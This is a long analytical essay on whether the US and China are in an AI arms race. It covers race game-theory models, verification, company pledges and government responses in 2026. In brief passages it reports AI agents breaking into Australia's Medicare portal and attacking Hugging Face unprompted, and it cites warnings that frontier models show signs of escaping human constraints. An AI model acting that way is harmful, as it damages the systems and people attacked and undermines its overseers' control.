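In the middle row, a leader that chose 0.6 instead of 0.4 would lose. The trailing team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4, and winning at that level is worth more to the trailing team than the 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win. Although the trailing team never wins this race, the threat that it might is enough to make the leader cut its precautions.

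### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when chance determines how capable each team is. They drew capabilities evenly from a range between 0 and *μ*. Cutting precautions can add at most 1 to a team's score, so when *μ* is large, skill matters more than recklessness. For an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

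| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add risk because the two most capable teams are likely to be closer together. But when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is large, extra teams can reduce risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

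More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that discovers a close rival has a reason to cut corners on safety. But when enmity and *μ* are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

If this is right, rival governments should be more careful about exchanging capability scores than safety methods. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

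### Where later models differ

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They used a number called decisiveness, *m*, to set how much a lead in score counts:

Chance that team 1 wins = e^(*m* × score 1) / (e^(*m* × score 1) + e^(*m* × score 2))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. A team 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

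Luck makes the race safer, because a team gains less by cutting corners if the result depends partly on chance. It also changes the finding about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above an *m* of about 6 in one of their examples. When luck matters more, openness mainly lets some teams see that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile.

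They illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented the rush. But the example fits only partly, since the United States kept building after learning this and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

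Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which either team's technology can cause a disaster, not just the winner's. This is more realistic for AI, since the second-best developer also releases its models. They found that both teams then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

A wider lead always makes the race safer in the original model, but not in the one Stafford, Trager and Dafoe present in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, states learn about a technology over time and choose whether to use it before they know how to make it safe. The trailing state waits if it is weak or if enmity is moderate. If enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe version because that is its only chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the trailing state catches up.

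The original model supports the argument that export controls on chips allow more time for safety work. In the later model, a longer American lead could instead make a capable and hostile China more reckless. Which result applies depends on how much China fears an American win, which cannot be determined from either model.

Stafford and colleagues also found that if safety research makes the most powerful version of a technology somewhat safer, a state that had been holding back may decide to use it. This effect, called risk compensation, can cancel out the safety improvement or even increase the overall risk.

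### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Both teams in the original model could do better with a truce when the lead is small. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's expected payoff from racing is 0.2 and the trailing team's is 0. If both took full precautions and had an equal chance of winning, each could expect 0.5. With a lead of 0.6, the leader would expect 0.6 from racing and refuse such a truce. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly argues that a truce between the United States and China makes more sense the closer their contest is.

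But a truce also has to survive the temptation to cheat. Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses nuclear weapons as an example. Suppose building them costs a state 1, and if only one state has them, it can take 2 from the other. If its rival doesn't build, a state that builds gains 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. If its rival does build, a state that builds loses 1 instead of 2. Both states therefore build and end up worse off than if neither had.

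In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and the rabbit if the other won't. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue in Fortune that competition over AI is more like a stag hunt, because the United States and China would both gain from trade and from avoiding dangerous mistakes.

The following payoffs, which are invented, make AI development a stag hunt:

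| | The other state shows restraint | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **A state that shows restraint gets** | 4 | 0 |
| **A state that races gets** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other state shows restraint. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2. Restraint is better if 4*p* > *p* + 2, or *p* > 2/3. A state that is 60% sure its rival will show restraint should still race, even though both states would prefer joint restraint.

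Swapping the 4 and the 3 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. A state then does better by racing even if it is certain that the other will not, so reassurance alone won't help.

### What verification changes

Verification lets one party to an agreement check that another is keeping it. It makes restraint more attractive because it reduces what a state gains by cheating and what a compliant state loses if the other cheats.

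Suppose inspectors sometimes catch a cheating state early enough for the other state to start racing too, so that both end up with 2. If they succeed half the time, racing against a restrained rival is worth 2.5 on average instead of 3, and restraint against a racing rival is worth 1 instead of 0. Restraint is then the better choice for a state that is more than 40% sure its rival will also show restraint. If inspectors succeed 80% of the time, that threshold falls to 18%.

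Verification can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Take the version where racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint 3. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, and a caught cheat gets 2, the expected payoff from cheating is 4(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 4 − 2*q*. This is less than 3 if *q* is more than one-half. If sanctions reduce a caught cheat's payoff by another 1, *q* only needs to be more than one-third. A heavier penalty can therefore make up for weaker inspections, which is the relationship behind Wagman's requirement that cheating be detectable and carry a penalty.

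All of this assumes that inspectors find the cheating in time. If one state discovers a secret project only after the other has finished it, the discovery is of little use.

Negotiators have long argued about how much checking is enough. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and that August they signed a narrower treaty with Britain that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes.

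*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes checks on the computing power used for AI. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's reporting rule, and monitor those above 10²². Governments would track chips from the factory, send inspectors to data centres and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site.

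Sixteen H100s running at their full 16-bit speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which gives inspectors time to find them. They would take only about a week to perform 10²². A cheat could therefore hide small training runs much more easily than large ones.

Better algorithms would weaken this system, because developers could train a dangerous model with less computing power. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict some research, although compliance would be harder to verify than the location of a chip. They accept that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

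### What race framing changes

Race framing can make restraint less likely by changing what a government expects its rival to do. In the stag hunt above, a government that is 70% sure of its rival's restraint should hold back, because the expected payoff is 2.8 for restraint and 2.7 for racing. If the rival's leaders then start to talk about winning the AI race and the government's confidence falls to 60%, it should race, even though the technology has not changed.

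The claim of an arms race can also change what governments think they have to lose. If officials become convinced that coming second means domination by the other country, their enmity in the original model rises. When the lead is 0.2, raising enmity from 0.25 to 1 cuts the leader's safety level from 0.8 to 0.2. In the stag hunt, if officials come to value racing alone at 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

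Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could try to show its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten them. They mainly worry that a frightened state might take extreme action to stop American development. In the original model, the same reassurance would lower enmity and allow both sides to be more careful. It would have to be convincing, though, which is harder for a government that describes dominance as its goal.

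### Whether mutual restraint is rational

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. This is a stronger claim than saying that both would be better off under mutual restraint, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is rational for each state separately only if it values joint restraint more than racing while the other holds back, and is confident enough that the other will hold back too.

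In their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly address confidence, arguing that constraints on frontier development can be verified, reported on and independently audited. The first claim depends heavily on this one, because even in a stag hunt, a state that cannot check on its rival may be right to race.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the ethics and AI chair at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues that a pause can serve a state's own interest under specific conditions. It treats whether those conditions exist now as a separate question.

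Others think the payoffs favour racing. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation produces the most economic growth but each state's best choice is to sabotage the other. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that both countries will race even if they know the technology is unsafe, because everyone shares the risk of disaster but only the winner gets the prize.

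The last argument overstates how attractive the prize is, because a disaster would also ruin the winner. In the original model, a state that is certain to win but has a 50% chance of causing a disaster has an expected utility of 0.5. With an enmity of 1, it would get the same from a fully safe truce with equal odds of winning. The argument is much stronger if no truce is available, because a state that expects its rival to race anyway, and sees the rival's victory as no better than a disaster, loses nothing by risking one.

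In a 2026 paper for NIPP, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat, because American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. In the stag hunt, this means that *p* is close to zero and the United States should race. The risk of cheating is a good reason to reject an agreement that relies on promises, but a weaker reason to reject inspections, which are meant to make such promises unnecessary.

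A harder problem is that China may value joint restraint less than the United States does, because China would be stuck in second place. If China values joint restraint at 2.5 and racing alone at 3, it faces a prisoner's dilemma while the United States faces a stag hunt, and restraint fails even if both sides understand the game perfectly. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept permanent second place, and wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

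In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager propose an incentive instead. They model a pact in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Such a pact can be self-enforcing if each side would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

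### What the models leave out

These models mostly treat a state as one player with fixed preferences. A real government's preferences can change at an election, and its leaders may gain votes or budgets from a race that is bad for the country. Changing preferences also make a government's promises less credible. For example, the 2024 US dialogue with China lapsed after Trump took office.

Each country also has several developers. In the original model with known capabilities, if each team's capability is set by chance, the average gap between the two best of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1). The gap halves when the number of teams grows from two to five. The closest rival of a leading American company may be another American company, so a truce between governments would do little unless each government could bind its own firms. Connor Martin thinks the industry's competing incentives could make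 a slowdown unlikely, as he writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* for the Council on Foreign Relations.

Companies also have options besides racing and stopping for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company pause work on more capable models and resume if the others do not follow. The option to resume limits what the company can lose by pausing first. But Irving acknowledges that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really pausing, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

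In the original model, every precaution slows a team down. In practice, some safety work makes a product better, and in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter pointed out that teams need a degree of safety for their AI to be useful at all. Suppose customers refuse to buy anything with a safety level below 0.3, so that teams gain no speed in the race by going below that level. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader could then choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.2. However, customers may insist only on the kinds of safety they notice, such as fewer wrong answers, and these may do little to prevent a disaster.

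The original model also ends when one team finishes, but it is unclear whether AI development has a finish line. Another article in Lawfare argues that it does not, because military technologies spread quickly and a temporary lead brings only small rewards. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, however, calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post".

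If a lead is only temporary, losing one round matters less, and even rivals have reason to be careful. With an enmity of 0.1, a lead of 0.2 is enough for the leader to take full precautions. Repeated rounds also make cheating less attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3 and 2, a state that breaks an agreement gains 1 in that round, but loses 1 in every later round if its rival responds by racing in all of them. This does not deter a state that expects a single breakthrough to end the contest, because it expects no later rounds.

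## Evidence for and against the arms race claim

Game theory can show how a race would reduce safety, but not whether the United States and China are in one. The arms race claim is that one state changes its AI policy, another sees the change as a threat, both speed up AI development in response, and safety falls. The United States clearly changed its policy in January 2025, so the dispute is about the later steps.

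### Whether each government reacts to the other

If a government feels threatened by a rival's policy, its own plans and budgets should cite that policy as a reason to move faster. American officials have cited China in this way for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a journalistic investigation, dates American fears of losing a race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 a federal commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned about China's plans and progress and called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI.

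Officials can also cite the race to justify decisions they have already made. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was "right to rescind the Biden EO", but Trump can hardly have been responding to a model released that day. In *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (Hass, 2026), David Edelman, who advised President Obama on technology, says the race looks to him more like "a rationalization of policy" in the United States than the main motive for it.

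China's plans respond to American policy most clearly on chips, where the latest five-year plan aims to overcome American controls. There is less evidence of a response on AI more broadly. China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, is mainly about strengthening the economy and coping with demographic change, according to Transformer. Neither Transformer's investigation nor the Brookings discussion that Hass led identifies a Chinese document that cites American deregulation as a reason to speed up. Losing access to chips seems to have worried Beijing far more than the repeal of paperwork requirements for some American companies.

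Published plans may leave out a secret programme. But Transformer found no concerted effort by the Chinese government to pool the country's computing power, which a large state project to build human-level AI would require. Edelman doesn't think the race is purely an American invention. He told Hass that the idea is "more baked into the dynamic in China", where he sees a political and economic need to compete.

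### Whether development sped up in response

If the policy changes of 2025 contributed to an arms race, spending should have risen faster afterwards than its earlier trend, and companies or officials should have cited the other country as a reason for the extra spending.

The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or roughly 31% a year, Transformer reports. This growth is consistent with an arms race, but one that began before Trump returned to office.

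Private spending is hundreds of times larger. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told Hass in June 2026 that by some estimates, American spending on data centres and computing would reach $1 trillion or more in 2027. He attributes this mainly to a race among American laboratories to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. The total alone can't show whether he is right, because fear of China, fear of American competitors and hope of profit would all increase spending.

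Technical progress did speed up. METR, which evaluates AI, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the prediction errors of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This acceleration came about a year after Trump revoked Biden's order, but ending the order's reporting duties can't have saved companies much time, and the acceleration has a technical explanation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, and that this is happening across the industry.

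### Whether safety work has suffered

The clearest confirmation of the last step would be a developer that cut a safety test and said a rival had forced it to. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The clause doesn't show that OpenAI has cut any tests, and it would apply whether the rival was American or Chinese.

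The US government has come closer to confirming the arms race claim than any developer. When Trump ordered officials to undo what agencies had done under Biden's order, he said the goal was American dominance in AI. This directly links the loss of a safety requirement to competition between states. However, developers did not necessarily test their models less once they no longer had to report the results, and most of the large ones still have testing duties in Europe.

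### The case for the claim

American officials describe AI development as a contest that one side must win. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip that Hass played at the Brookings discussion. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

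Race language in one country can affect people in the other. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the White House published its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is the most direct evidence that the 2025 policy change weakened support for safety in China, but it is one person's remark, heard second-hand. China also presented its own plan for global AI governance that same week.

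The United States and China also both restrict exports of AI technology. The United States accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract capabilities from American models, ABC News reports, and China accuses the United States of wanting a "monopoly of the AI industry". These restrictions look like an arms race because each government can cite the other's actions to justify its own. But an export control holds back a rival rather than strengthening the state that imposes it, and the American controls led to a build-up mainly in one industry, Chinese chipmaking.

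Companies have often used China as an argument against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the US Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan, to support requests as different as faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. Transformer documents all of these cases, and quotes Samm Sacks as saying that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

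Warnings about China have had limited success as a tactic against AI regulation in California. They may have contributed to Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, but his main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, the state's incident-reporting law.

### The case against it

AI companies were competing with each other before governments took much interest, and they stood to gain from presenting the contest as a national one. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. Defence companies gave similar warnings and won large contracts.

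Some companies use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States should keep advanced chips from China to stay ahead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. Since both cite the race but reach opposite conclusions, it can't be the only thing that determines either company's position.

American policy towards China also changed less in January 2025 than the claim suggests. Biden introduced the chip controls in 2022, and Axios reporters found that almost every conversation with his senior officials about AI came back to China. Some of his advisers believed AGI was close and that the first country to build it might gain a permanent advantage. Several of Trump's advisers reject that idea. For David Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is closer to ordinary commercial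 competition than to a race for a decisive weapon.

This history is good evidence against the claim that the policy changes of 2025 started an arms race, but it does little to rebut the view that both administrations have contributed to one since 2022.

### China's priorities

Many specialists think China is not trying to win the race Americans describe. The AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and the new five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", according to Transformer. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Chan describes the official attitude as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He told Hass that Beijing wants AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and that even the Chinese founders who talk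 about AGI mostly don't treat it as their overriding goal.

Funding and scientific opinion in China are also evidence against the arms race claim. Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, had raised about $2 billion, including its share offering, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. One of them, Andrew Yao, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. He thinks true AGI will need a body to act in the physical world.

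However, China's emphasis on adoption may partly result from the chip shortage. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that this emphasis suits a country with strong industry and plenty of data but fewer advanced chips. If China's supply of chips improves, its priorities could change. Countries can also compete over adoption. Edelman thinks a country gains power from AI by spreading it through the economy, and he compares China's cheap open models to its earlier success in 5G mobile networks.

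In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that weakens the claim that Beijing ignores superintelligence. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Earlier that year, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had told Transformer that the party saw AI as a tool for its economic, political and social goals. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, he said the essay contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

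A government that takes superintelligence seriously might want to build it first or want nobody to build it. The Qiushi essay is about danger and governance, so it fits the second attitude better. It may also help China's diplomacy by making its new AI governance institutions look necessary. The essay alone does not establish government policy, but on 3 November China's planning agency, which had compared AI to electricity, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The Chinese outlet ifeng reported this in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

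These plans count against the last step of the arms race claim, because a government that expected safety rules to make it lose the race would be unlikely to rush to pass them. How much they count depends on the details, since China could write strict rules for chatbots and services that the public uses while exempting its military and leading laboratories.

### The argument that the safer side should lead

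Some people accept that there is a race but do not blame policy for it. They argue that several countries can build powerful AI, that some will do so whatever the others say, and that the most careful developers in democratic countries should therefore stay ahead.

Anthropic is the best-known company to hold this view. In its statement on the 2025 Paris summit, it wrote that democracies must lead so that authoritarian countries cannot use AI to "establish global military dominance". In a later paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack foreign governments and companies. It describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" and held back mainly by a lack of computing power, and attributes the American lead partly to export controls.

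This position does not depend on China's current plans, because a government that now cares mostly about factories could change its mind within months if a rival built far more powerful AI. A leading company can also raise standards at other companies, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives an example from recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

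Critics reply that a narrow lead leaves no room for caution, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Amodei himself called a six-week delay "very substantial" in November, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He also admits that a company that stays ahead makes the whole field move faster.

Another question is who decides which side is safer. American models are often harder to trick into giving dangerous answers than Chinese ones, but the agents that broke into Australia's Medicare portal and attacked Hugging Face were American. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the use of China to justify an American lead. It cites dangers that Amodei himself expects from AI, including a "global totalitarian dictatorship" and propaganda so effective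 that it is addictive. A democracy that won the race would hold the same power, and its citizens would have to trust it not to misuse that power.

### Research on race framing

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at the University of Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race may do harm even if no race exists. They thought that such talk would make countries less willing to cooperate and leave less time to discuss how to use AI well. It might also persuade governments to start racing. An actual race would tempt developers to skimp on safety and could give the winner too much power.

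Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-authored the research on which the Transformer investigation is based. He now calls the idea of a race towards a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The investigation provides strong evidence of who promoted the idea and what they stood to gain. It discloses that Transformer's main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded think tanks that shaped Biden's policy on China. The investigation's evidence about the effects of promoting the idea is weaker, because a company that warns about China and then wins a contract might have won it anyway.

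In an early experiment, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 to test how messages about an AI arms race affected their opinions, and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They first told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read a nationalist message about staying ahead of China, some read about the dangers of an arms race, some read an appeal to common humanity, and the rest read nothing more. The nationalist message made little difference to people's opinions, but the message about danger made them less willing to spend more on military AI.

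Zhang and Dafoe's result suggests that the public is harder to frighten into supporting a race than Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. But everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had already heard that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of that idea. It also involved members of the public, who do not set budgets. A better test would show officials the same facts about China's AI industry, described to some as a race and to others as ordinary competition, and then ask which policies they would choose.

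Framing AI development as a race can also make cooperation politically harder. Transformer reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". This political difficulty did not rule out talks, since Trump himself agreed to an AI dialogue with China soon afterwards.

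### What the companies proposed in September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies said that they wanted to slow down. Their reasons for not doing so alone are a useful test of the arms race claim. They should mainly have cited China if rivalry between states keeps them from slowing down, or each other if commercial rivalry does.

On 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed in social media posts. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest laboratories, which rarely agree, endorsed slower development within nine hours.

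Amodei said he changed his position because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet. In 2023, he had seen little sense in a pause because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

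Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. This is the only step Anthropic committed to. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is "legally challenging". Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

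Altman's proposals were less detailed. He called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules to act.

Amodei suggested that an agreement with China start with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with enough to deter an attack. He argued that a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little of its strategic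 advantage.

### How the two governments responded

Amodei asked the government to help companies coordinate. Trump objected within two days, citing the race with China. He said stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States, and wrote on social media that "We are leading China, and all others."

China's government also objected to the essay, because Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. The Chinese foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called his plan a "Cold War playbook", ABC News reports. This supports one part of the arms race claim, since Chinese officials saw a threat in a plan that Amodei presented as a safety measure. But they objected to chip controls rather than deregulation, and they did not say that China would speed up in response. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese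 ambassador to Washington, said the same week that the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI.

The companies had asked for help in slowing down together. On 29 September Trump instead brought them to Washington to sign the voluntary White House Accord, in which they promised to supervise themselves. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

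### What they had done by December

Anthropic reported the most specific steps. It had started working with embedded evaluators and had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable.

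OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the month Anthropic's shares began trading.

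The table separates what a company could do alone from what depended on others:

| Proposal | Who had to agree | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Each company for itself | Anthropic had begun; OpenAI had promised to follow |
| Delay in training the next model | Each company for itself | Anthropic had delayed by at least six weeks |
| Wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Each company for a short wait; all of them for a long one | Anthropic was trying 14 days and wanted a law requiring 60 to 90 |
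| Common standards and limits on pace | Companies in democratic countries and their governments | Voluntary accord on controls and audits; Amodei was still asking for a law on pace |
| Limits agreed with China | Both governments | A dialogue and an incident channel, but no limits |

The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days shows how much competition shortens the wait. If a company with a three-month lead were the only one to wait 90 days, it could lose much of that lead, although it could still sell the model in the meantime. If a law made every company wait, none would fall behind its competitors by doing so.

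The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the delays Anthropic is willing to accept inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate today's AI from a point of no return, waiting 14 days each time would gain only 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do. He belongs to a camp that wants the companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because, he says, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

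Others doubt that the companies are sincere. When Anthropic earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, it said that the other leading laboratories would have to take part and prove that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the suggestion was "a genuine call to slow down". Limiting every company's pace would also suit the leading companies by helping to preserve their lead. The six-week delay and the shelved model are better evidence of sincerity than the essays, since both probably cost the companies money.

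### Which view September supports

The companies' behaviour fits the commercial explanation better than the arms race claim. Amodei blamed a possible race to the bottom on "commercial incentives", and he judged how far his delay set him back relative to other American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each took some steps without an agreement with China, which would make little sense if Chinese competition were the main obstacle to caution. They put off the more expensive steps until their competitors had to take them too.

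China mattered more in the arguments against going further. It was one of Amodei's reasons for ruling out a complete stop, and Trump's main stated reason for opposing the regulation that could have slowed every American company at once. Trump might have opposed it anyway, because he had been removing rules on AI companies since his first day back in office. But he has said he could accept guardrails that did not leave the United States far behind China, so evidence that a common limit on the pace of AI development would preserve the American lead might influence him somewhat.
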